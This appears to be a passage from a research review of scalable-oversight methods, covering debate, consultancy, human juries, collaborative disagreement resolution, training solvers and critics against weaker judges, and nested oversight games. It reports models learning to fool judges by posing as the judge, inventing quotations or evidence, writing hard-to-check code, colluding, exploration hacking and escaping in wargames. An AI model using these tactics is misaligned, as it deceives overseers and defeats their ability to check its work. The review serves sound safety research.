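A few checks made both judges worse. The smaller judge tended to check a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater more. The larger judge more often checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, which the checking model then rejected. For example, the judge asked whether the description said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said that the government had paid and did not mention a dispute, but the checking model answered no.

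With twenty checks, the larger judge made no errors, but it judged only 39 debates. A judge that was wrong 1.9% of the time would have a 47% chance of making no errors in 39 debates, so it is unclear whether twenty checks were better than none. The harm from one or two checks is more certain, since each was tested in 318 debates.

In the theorems about debate, the opponent chooses which step the judge checks, and the whole case depends on that step. Here the judge chose a bad question and gave its answer too much weight. Letting the honest debater choose might help, but the dishonest debater would need the same right, and the judge would still have to recognise which checked statement was decisive.

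### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges who read about an invented story start with no opinion, but an overseer usually has one, if only because the system has been right before. Recchia and colleagues tested how such an opinion affects oversight by giving 106 people 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

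The people with suggestions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so 20 minutes of human research per question did not improve on its accuracy. After the research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

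If someone weighs evidence properly, research should lower their confidence in wrong answers on average, because some searches will expose the error. Their confidence can reasonably rise in a particular case, since failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. But here research raised confidence in wrong answers on average, which is why Recchia and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

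Recchia and colleagues did not test a debate with several rounds. In a preliminary experiment with 192 other participants, people who talked to GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for people who also read one argument for each answer. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that simply gave its own answer.

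Very persuasive agents could make this worse. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Such skill is dangerous when a single AI advises the judge with no opponent. In a debate the opponent has it too, so the result depends on whether equal skill on both sides favours the truth. Khan's experiments suggest that it does when the debaters can quote a text, but the pattern was weaker and less consistent in Kenton's experiments on questions without one.

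In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can change people's minds. They analysed the answers of 507 people across several experiments. For these they had written 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and laboratory-grown embryo models. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then concluded that they were not viable. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

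Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultants changed plenty of minds, but in both directions:

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 people | 4 of 38 people |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 people | 18 of 41 people |

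Debate corrected people about three times as often as it misled them. Consultancy did both about equally often, as expected when the consultant defends the false statement half the time. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68.

The size of the benefit is less certain. With 92 people, a score of 57.6% is not reliably better than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. But Carro and colleagues showed debates to two further groups before letting them discuss the question, and accuracy rose by 11 points in one and 4 in the other. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a modest gain that is unlikely to be due to chance.

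Another group answered a question about a related statement that the debate had not covered. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the statement they had judged before the debate. People may have learned something about the wider subject, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

Weaker models gained less from the same debates:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
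|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already answered most questions correctly, so debate had more opportunities to turn right answers into wrong ones than to correct mistakes.

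The researchers also told models to adopt a true or a false belief about the general topic, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but left Claude Sonnet 4's roughly unchanged. When Sonnet was told to adopt a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate. These results do not show that people are more open-minded than models, because the models were told both to hold the belief and to give it up if the debate provided strong enough reasons, and some may have followed the first instruction more closely.

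Judging by the table, someone who copied GPT-5.2's first answers would have been right about 85% of the time, far more often than the people who read the debates. Deferring to a model works well as long as the model is honest and knows the answer, but debate is meant for cases where the overseer cannot assume this. An experiment that finds debate better than a consultant forced to lie half the time does not show whether debate is also better than trusting a mostly reliable model, so Carro's experiment does not fill the gap that Recchia and colleagues identified.

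### Human juries

Voudouris and colleagues proposed juries as a defence against judges' errors. Carro and colleagues tested the idea by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate, and the researchers worked out how each group would have voted. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study.

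Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the individual voters have. If three independent voters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

This gives 65% when p is 60% and 43% when p is 45%. Voting therefore lowers measured accuracy before a debate, when people are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and raises it afterwards, when they are slightly more likely to be right. Part of the apparent gain thus comes from counting groups instead of individuals. Weighting by confidence also helps only a little, adding two correct groups out of 72.

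If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 41 independent voters to be right 90% of the time. Voters who share a misconception are not independent. In the groups where most members began with a false belief about the general topic, the accuracy of confidence-weighted voting rose from 19% to 44% after the debate, which is still below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Discussion did not help the human judges. In one condition, people who had read a debate talked it over in small groups for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% among people who discussed the question with two AI models, but the increase was not significant.

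Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's view, and in panels that did not require a consensus, those who were right switched more often than those who were wrong (26% against 18%). In panels of different models this pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. The models in those panels were also told to play people of different backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change final accuracy.

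These results favour collecting independent votes over asking judges to agree. Carro's debaters had to argue for statements the researchers had chosen in advance, so the results do not show that a jury could resist being fooled by a debater who searches for the claim most likely to fool it.

### Letting the advisers settle the dispute

If a weak judge cannot follow a debate, the agents could try to resolve their disagreement before the judge decides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea from human mediation. Two agents that have given different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

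They tested the method on 620 cases from difficult multiple-choice exams, choosing questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one of them was right. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B. The average results were:

| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Both advisers argue independently | 57.0% |
| Advisers resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

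The collaborative method beat debate by 12.9 percentage points. Debate did no better than picking one of the advisers' answers at random, and it did worse than letting each adviser make its case without hearing the other. Hearing the advisers attack each other seems to have made these weak judges perform worse. A stronger judge did slightly better with debate than with the collaborative method, though this comparison used only one pair of advisers.

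However, the advisers effectively made the decisions in the collaborative method. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. If the overseer had followed the stronger adviser in each pair, without any discussion or judge, accuracy would have been 64.6%. An overseer could identify the stronger adviser from the advisers' track records, so the benefit of the discussion is doubtful. One pair did about three points better together than its stronger member alone, and the other did about eight points worse.

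Even these honest advisers often settled on the wrong answer. In every case, one adviser started with the right answer, but in roughly a third of cases it gave that answer up. Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap*. To the judge, it looks the same as a disagreement the advisers resolved correctly.

Collusion would produce the same appearance on purpose. If the advisers agree on a falsehood, this judge will almost always accept it. Suppose they collude on a share c of questions and behave as they did in the experiment on the rest. The judge's accuracy is then about

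(1 − c) × 62.1%.

If the advisers collude on a tenth of questions, this falls to 56%. If they collude on a little over a fifth, it is no better than the 49.2% that the same judges achieved with honest debate. The average also understates the danger, because advisers could collude only on the questions that matter most to them.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions, and argue that debate and their collaborative method are similarly vulnerable if an adviser is fundamentally dishonest. A dishonest debater can indeed lose on purpose by arguing badly. But debate gives each agent a reason to expose the other, and an agent that stops arguing breaks the rules. The collaborative method removes that incentive and makes conceding normal, so an overseer who sees one adviser give way has no reason to be suspicious.

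In the experiments, GPT-4o switched to the other adviser's answer in 86% of its recorded moves, including many where its own answer had been right. A single dishonest adviser that refused to change its answer could probably persuade GPT-4o without any collusion.

An overseer could reduce these risks by asking a third agent to make the best case for the abandoned answer, so that the judge would hear an objection even when the first two advisers agreed. This would bring back some of the adversarial argument that weak judges found hard to follow, and it would protect against collusion only if the third agent had no reason to collude with the others.

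## Experiments in which agents are trained against a weaker judge

The judge's decisions did not change the models in those debates. Training is a harder test for the judge because every verdict changes the agent, so a mistaken approval encourages more answers of the same kind. Elasky and colleagues worked out when a critic helps a weak judge, but they did not test critics in training.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how far verdicts can drift from the truth. Suppose a share a of an agent's answers are right, and the judge approves a share f of the wrong answers and rejects a share m of the right ones. The judge's approval rate then exceeds the agent's real accuracy by

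(1 − a)f − am,

which cannot be more than 1 − a. An agent that is right 90% of the time can look at most 10 percentage points better than it is, while one that is right 20% of the time has room for 80. Testing a judge on a fixed agent measures f only for the wrong answers that agent happens to give. Training can raise f by moving the agent towards wrong answers that the judge likes.

Zhou had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had approved. The model had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Models from other developers, which had played no part in the training, also approved more of its wrong answers afterward. Even a panel of three models from different families, all of which had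 to approve an answer, accepted 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44%. When the model could reason normally and was right 84% of the time, the judge overestimated its accuracy by only 9 percentage points.

### Training on human approval

People can be fooled in the same way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked 45 people to check the answers and programs. The checkers could read the passages and run the programs, but had only three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program.

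| Task | Reward in training | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Model of judgements on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | Model of general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct than before. The model answering questions about passages learned to invent more believable evidence and to stop contradicting itself. The programs became harder to read, so the checkers relied on a few tests of their own, which many wrong programs passed. In one case, a program from the trained model passed all the checker's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58%, but its mistake was easy to see.

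Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the training set-up caused much of the effect that paper reported. The reward models for the passage questions never saw the passages. The agent saw only the beginning of each passage, which in more than 85% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could seldom find the right answer and got no extra reward when it did, so it had little to learn except how to persuade. Chandna and colleagues gave both the agent and the reward model the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the agent was exploiting the reward model.

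They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues told them that the flawed rewards were deliberate. The original experiment is therefore better evidence of what an agent learns when its reward cannot track the truth than of how often this happens in ordinary training. A large capability gap could create the same situation, because a judge that cannot follow the agent's work is much like a reward model that has not seen the passage.

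### DeepMind's solver and critic

Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first improvement, in debates about passages the judge could not read. In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which tests whether a critic can protect a judge that sees everything the agents say to it.

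The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. One copy, the solver, wrote a solution, and another copy, the critic, argued against it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training, judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that but soon overtook it. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the true answers only to measure results.

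The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. If six verdicts favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. After training, developers would use only the solver's first answer.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
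| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with true answers raised the peak by 4.7 points, and adding a critic raised it by 2.1. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge. This figure is rough, because the researchers ran the training with true answers only once. If that peak were really 75.9%, the low end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered almost two-thirds of the gap. They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate reached a higher peak than training without a critic, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

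Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This difference matters more than the two extra points, because a developer with no true answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall. A method that stays near its peak is therefore much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

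The solver without a critic learned crude tricks, inserting comments into its solutions that posed as the judge or as an opponent. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all cases by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not pose as anyone else.

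Fooling a judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. An agent trained on true answers earned much higher rewards on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference was small for agents trained with the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with certain problems. If so, a few exploitable questions in training could teach an agent to fool the judge on many others.

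Simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two of the solver's attempts and picked the better one, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Comparison alone is not enough, at least when nobody points out the flaws in either solution. Making the solver write in short numbered steps also lowered accuracy.

It is less clear whether the critic needs to be trained too. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, a fixed critic worked no better than no critic. But the researchers note that Gould and colleagues (2026) found that optimising the critic added little when they selected the best of many sampled arguments as a substitute for training.

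### Helping a weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The solver exploited this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, so that accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge had achieved with one critique. The extra round had made no difference to the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable.

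This is encouraging, because developers can add rounds more easily than they can improve a judge. But when facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver used the extra round to reply with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both sides, so the extra round may have helped by making each side's bluffs less effective.

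The critic had the knowledge it needed to classify solutions. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic directly for classifying them correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict. Such problems with the judge could become the main limit on what debate can achieve as agents become more capable relative to their judges.

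### Critics that exploit the judge

DeepMind limited its critic to 50, 100 or 150 words per critique, depending on the run. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer. The judge tended to favor longer arguments, so the critic soon won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed.

To see why a dominant critic is so harmful, let t be the share of right solutions the judge approves and f the share of wrong ones. By getting a problem right instead of wrong, the solver gains on average

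t − f.

If the judge rejects every solution because the critic always wins, or approves every solution, the solver gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so it has no incentive to be right. Training needs a judge that treats right and wrong solutions differently, and either the solver or the critic can eliminate that difference by becoming too persuasive.

Word limits prevented the takeover, but they may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error. A 150-word critique might be long enough to explain a mistake in a competition problem but far too short for one in a large program. A developer could notice a complete takeover without knowing the correct answers, because the critic's success rate would approach 100%. If the critic won 60% of the time, it would be much harder to tell whether it was finding real errors or convincing the judge of errors that don't exist.

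The DeepMind researchers contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a solver and a critic on mathematics in a similar way. The solver's accuracy rose in that study too, but the judge got worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

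The solver could improve despite this because t stayed above f. Suppose a harsh critic lowers the judge's approval of right solutions from 90% to 40%, and of wrong ones from 50% to 10%. The gap between the two rates, which is the solver's reward for being right, falls only from 40 points to 30. Such a judge may still help with training, but it would be useless for deciding which finished work to accept, because it rejects most of the right solutions.

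DeepMind's researchers think the results differed partly because Wells and colleagues used a solver that could already do most of its problems, and so had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models. Word limits probably mattered too, since DeepMind's own critic exploited the judge without them.

Prover-estimator debate ought to leave less room for rhetoric, because the estimator gives probabilities instead of arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play it, using questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without clear improvement. The prover barely changed during training and often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can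 find. That may be right, but their main models had only a billion parameters, and larger ones also failed to learn the game. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether skilled players would be honest.

### Could the solver and critic collude?

The two players' rewards for a verdict always add up to 1, which removes one motive for collusion. Players are also penalized for exceeding the word limit or using the wrong format, but each can avoid these penalties without the other's help.

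DeepMind's training method discourages the solver and critic from learning to help each other, even though they share the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). It fixes the debate up to a certain turn, samples several versions of that turn, and trains the model to favor the versions that earned the most reward for the player whose turn it was. The critic will usually earn more by exposing an error than by overlooking it, and the solver's gain from the critic's silence does not count towards the critic's reward. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions.

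This pressure works only if the critic sometimes tries to expose the error, because training can reinforce only behaviour that the model tries. When a model deliberately avoids trying behaviour that training would reward, this is called *exploration hacking*. The safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* depends on avoiding exploration hacking, but the paper acknowledges that researchers know very little about how serious the problem is or how to prevent it.

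In a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team accepts that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. It plans to start with models that do not collude and train them in a way that "locally precludes collusion", meaning that training should discourage small steps towards collusion. This is a weaker guarantee than breaking up collusion that already exists.

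One experiment comes close to testing this. The researchers told the solver to give wrong final answers and the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack right ones, which together amounted to a plan for getting wrong answers approved. The solver followed its instructions at first, and sometimes revealed them with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But training overrode these instructions, and the solver's peak accuracy roughly matched that of a solver with normal instructions, even though the judge had been weakened. The critic kept inventing errors in correct solutions, which both its instructions and its reward encouraged.

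The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction is probably easier to override than a goal the model has acquired. The constant-sum rule also gives no protection when both players share a goal other than the reward. Irving and colleagues raised a more extreme possibility, in which an agent hacks the software running the debate so that both players win every time. They hoped the other agent would report the attempt in order to win, but it would have little reason to do so if the hack let it win anyway.

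### The judge's skill and the capability gap

DeepMind found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit, but weakening a judge also widens the gap between it and the agent, so either the judge's low skill or the gap could explain the result. If the judge's own skill determines how badly training goes wrong, a good enough judge could remain useful as agents overtake it, whereas if the gap does, judges have to keep improving along with the agents.

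In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small agents (0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters) against judges of different quality (0.6 to 8 billion parameters). The judges stayed fixed during training and had no critic to help them. Across 12 pairings of agent and judge, the agent's average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, although the judge approved more answers in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded this.

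The table shows the results for the smaller agent, which was right 33% of the time before training. *Discrimination* is the chance that the judge gives a random right answer a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. *Depth* shows how thoroughly the agent learned to fool the judge. It is

(f − f₀) / (1 − f₀),

where f₀ and f are the shares of wrong answers the judge approved before training and late in training. A depth of 1 means that the judge ended up approving every wrong answer.

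| Judge | Discrimination | Approval before and after | Accuracy after | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74% | 68%, 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 76% | 62%, 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 76% | 60%, 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 83% | 59%, 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84% | 60%, 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 57%, 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 47%, 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

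With the worst judges, the agent lost most of its ability to solve the problems while its approval rate reached 100%. Training the same agent on true answers left its accuracy at about 32%, so the judges' rewards probably caused the large drops in accuracy. But training on true answers did not clearly improve this agent either, so the training recipe may explain why its accuracy stayed flat under the better judges. For the larger agent, training on true answers raised accuracy by 5 points.

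Even the best judge approved some solutions with simple mistakes. In one of them, the agent correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between depth and the judge's discrimination was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Wang also measured the judge's lead, which is how far its discrimination exceeded the agent's accuracy after both were converted to log-odds. The lead's correlation with depth was only −0.30, and the interval included zero. One comparison directly contradicts the idea that the size of the lead determines how quickly training reaches a given depth. A 3B judge with a larger lead over its agent reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 training steps, while a 7B judge with a smaller lead took about 90.

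These results favour the judge's own skill as the explanation but do not establish it. With 12 pairings, Wang could not show that discrimination predicts depth better than the gap does. A judge's size is a poor substitute for measuring its discrimination, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged in depth from 0.37 to 0.85.

The study also provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the agents they oversee. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the agent. The exception was a 0.6B judge paired with a 1.5B agent, but they solved almost the same share of problems (58.5% and 61%). Wang saw no effect of the size gap in this pairing, but the judge came from a different model family and the comparison judge was already approving nearly every wrong answer. All the judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. Agents this small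 may also miss ways of fooling a judge that a more capable agent would find.

Zhou tested a promising defence that Wang did not: making the judge commit to its own answer before using the agent's. When Zhou only told the judge to solve the problem and compare, the judge still approved 72% of the wrong answers, because seeing the agent's answer influenced its own. When the judge had to commit first, it approved only 1.2%. If the judge's answer really is independent of the agent's, the judge can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so f cannot exceed the judge's own error rate.

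The judge in that test could solve about 93% of the problems. A judge that could solve only 20% would still reject many wrong answers, but would also reject about 80% of the right ones, because it approves only answers that match its own. The method also works only when two answers can match exactly, which rules out most programs and research plans.

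## Models and measurements of oversight in stages across a growing capability gap

When an agent is so much more capable than its judge that a single verdict would be unreliable, developers could try to bridge the capability gap in smaller steps. Nested oversight uses a chain of overseers, and recursive evaluation gives a human judge AI assistants. Both replace one hard judgement with several easier ones, and whether this makes oversight more reliable depends on how many errors each step misses.

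### Elo scores and skill at oversight

Engels and colleagues treat a single step as a game, which the overseer wins by catching or stopping a stronger agent. They rate both players with *Elo scores*, a system from chess in which only the difference between two scores matters. If the overseer's score is G and the agent's is A, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((A − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same score as the agent wins half the time. One that is 100 points ahead wins 64% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

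Each model has two scores in each game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the agent. Engels and colleagues fit these to the results of matches between pairs of models, then compare them with the models' general ability. Their measure of general ability is the score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that skill at the game, s, depends on general ability, g, in three straight pieces:

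- Below a threshold g₁, the model is too weak to play and s stays at a minimum, s₁.
- Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises steadily: s = s₁ + α(g − g₁).
- Above g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, and s stays at a maximum, s₂.

The slope α is how many points of game skill each point of general ability adds. A toddler is on the lower plateau at chess, and two superintelligent systems would both be on the upper plateau at noughts and crosses.

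To test this, Engels and colleagues used a simple version of the game Nim. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can then add enough to reach 21. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1, so the first player can always win by starting with 1. The models wrote programs to play the game. The weakest models' programs were about equally bad. Above that level, skill rose with general ability, then levelled off once models found the winning strategy. A few of the weaker models did not fit the curve, perhaps because Arena votes measure what people like as well as what a model can do.

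If overseers' performance plateaus first, making them more intelligent no longer helps, and agents can keep getting better at evading them. If agents' performance plateaus first, oversight could survive a very large capability gap. Nim shows that both plateaus can occur, but it has a perfect strategy that a schoolchild could learn, and nobody knows of one for auditing software.

### Four oversight games

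Engels and colleagues then had 14 models play four games that resemble oversight. They used the fitted scores to estimate how often nested oversight, with the best number of stages for each game, would succeed against an agent 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
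| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find a hidden enemy by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains hidden malicious behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis at a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less than two percentage points better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate looks far better than the other games because random play almost never wins those.

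The slopes are more informative than these totals. In debates about questions that invite common misconceptions, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, presumably because a more capable liar also faced a more capable opponent. On another set of questions, neither judges nor debaters improved much. In Mafia, stronger models were better at both roles, and overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, skill at attacking rose faster than skill at detecting, which is worrying because many agents already write code. However, the more capable attackers were only better at producing backdoors that worked. The overseer was just as likely to spot a working backdoor written by a strong model as one written by a weak model.

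The games give some idea of how skill at deceiving and skill at detecting grow across models told to play a part, but they are poor stand-ins for real oversight in other ways. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and each was in a single short program. In the wargame, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. It had its own habits, such as introducing a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot site, in 12% of the games. The weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart, so nobody observed an overseer facing an agent 400 points stronger. The figure for that gap comes from extending the fitted lines and assuming that no player reaches an upper plateau.

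More importantly, Engels and colleagues measured only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for multiple steps from them. No stage produced the overseer for the next one. Catching a player in the game Mafia does not make that player trustworthy, but nested oversight requires each overseer to turn a stronger system into one that people can trust.

### Why more stages help and then hurt

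Suppose an overseer has a 300-point advantage in an oversight game over an agent of equal general ability, perhaps because hiding a fault is harder than noticing one. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both players, and that the final agent is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. With n equal stages, each agent is 400/n points above its overseer, so the overseer's lead in the game is 300 − 400/n. If the stages are independent and every one must succeed, the chance of success is

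[1 + 10^((400/n − 300)/400)]^(−n).

| Stages | Ability gap per stage | Overseer's lead in the game | Success per stage | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | −100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 133 | 167 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 76% | 33% |

Adding a stage makes every step easier but creates one more chance to fail. A single stage succeeds 36% of the time, so two stages do better if each succeeds more than 60% of the time (60% of 60% is 36%), and here each succeeds 64% of the time. With three stages, each would have to succeed about 74% of the time to match two, but each succeeds only 72% of the time. However short the steps are, no stage can succeed more than 85% of the time, which is the overseer's success rate against an agent of equal ability. With ten stages, the overall chance of success is 13%.

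What matters most is therefore the overseer's advantage at equal ability. With no advantage, one stage would succeed 9% of the time and two stages only 6%, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single stage is then best whatever the gap. With an enormous advantage, the best number of stages approaches

gap × ln(10) / 400,

or about one stage for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, that would be eight or nine stages.

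Choosing the best number of stages slows the decline in success as the gap grows but doesn't stop it. If the gap in the example doubles to 800 points, the best choice is four stages, and all four succeed together only 17% of the time. Engels and colleagues contrast such figures with US safety standards for nuclear reactors, which require the chance of core damage to be less than 1 in 10,000 per year. To reach even 99% success across a gap of 400 points, the overseer in the example would need an advantage of about 1,120 points instead of 300. Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of systems.

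Multiplying the success rates assumes that the stages are independent. If two stages, each with a 64% success rate, always succeeded or failed together, the overall rate would be 64% instead of 41%. But a failure can also cause further failures. An untrustworthy agent that gets through one stage becomes the overseer in the next, where it could deliberately approve another untrustworthy agent.

There is little direct evidence that short steps work better. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters improved more when it learned from a model of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion. But the larger teacher was probably also better in absolute terms, so either the shorter step or the better teacher could explain the result. The evidence on judge hacking is ambiguous in the same way.

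### Building an overseer out of weaker parts

Nested oversight puts a whole system in charge at each step. An alternative is to keep a person in charge and build up the help that person gets. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call one version of this *iterated amplification*. It works like this:

1. A person takes a question and splits it into easier subquestions.
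2. Copies of the current agent answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training teaches the agent to give that answer directly, without splitting the question.
5. The person repeats the process with the improved agent.

The agent starts by answering at random, so at first the person gets no help and the agent learns only to copy simple answers. Once the agent can give those, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions. As long as the person working with several copies of the agent does better than one copy alone, the agent has something better to imitate. If all goes well, it eventually approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of that person could work out.

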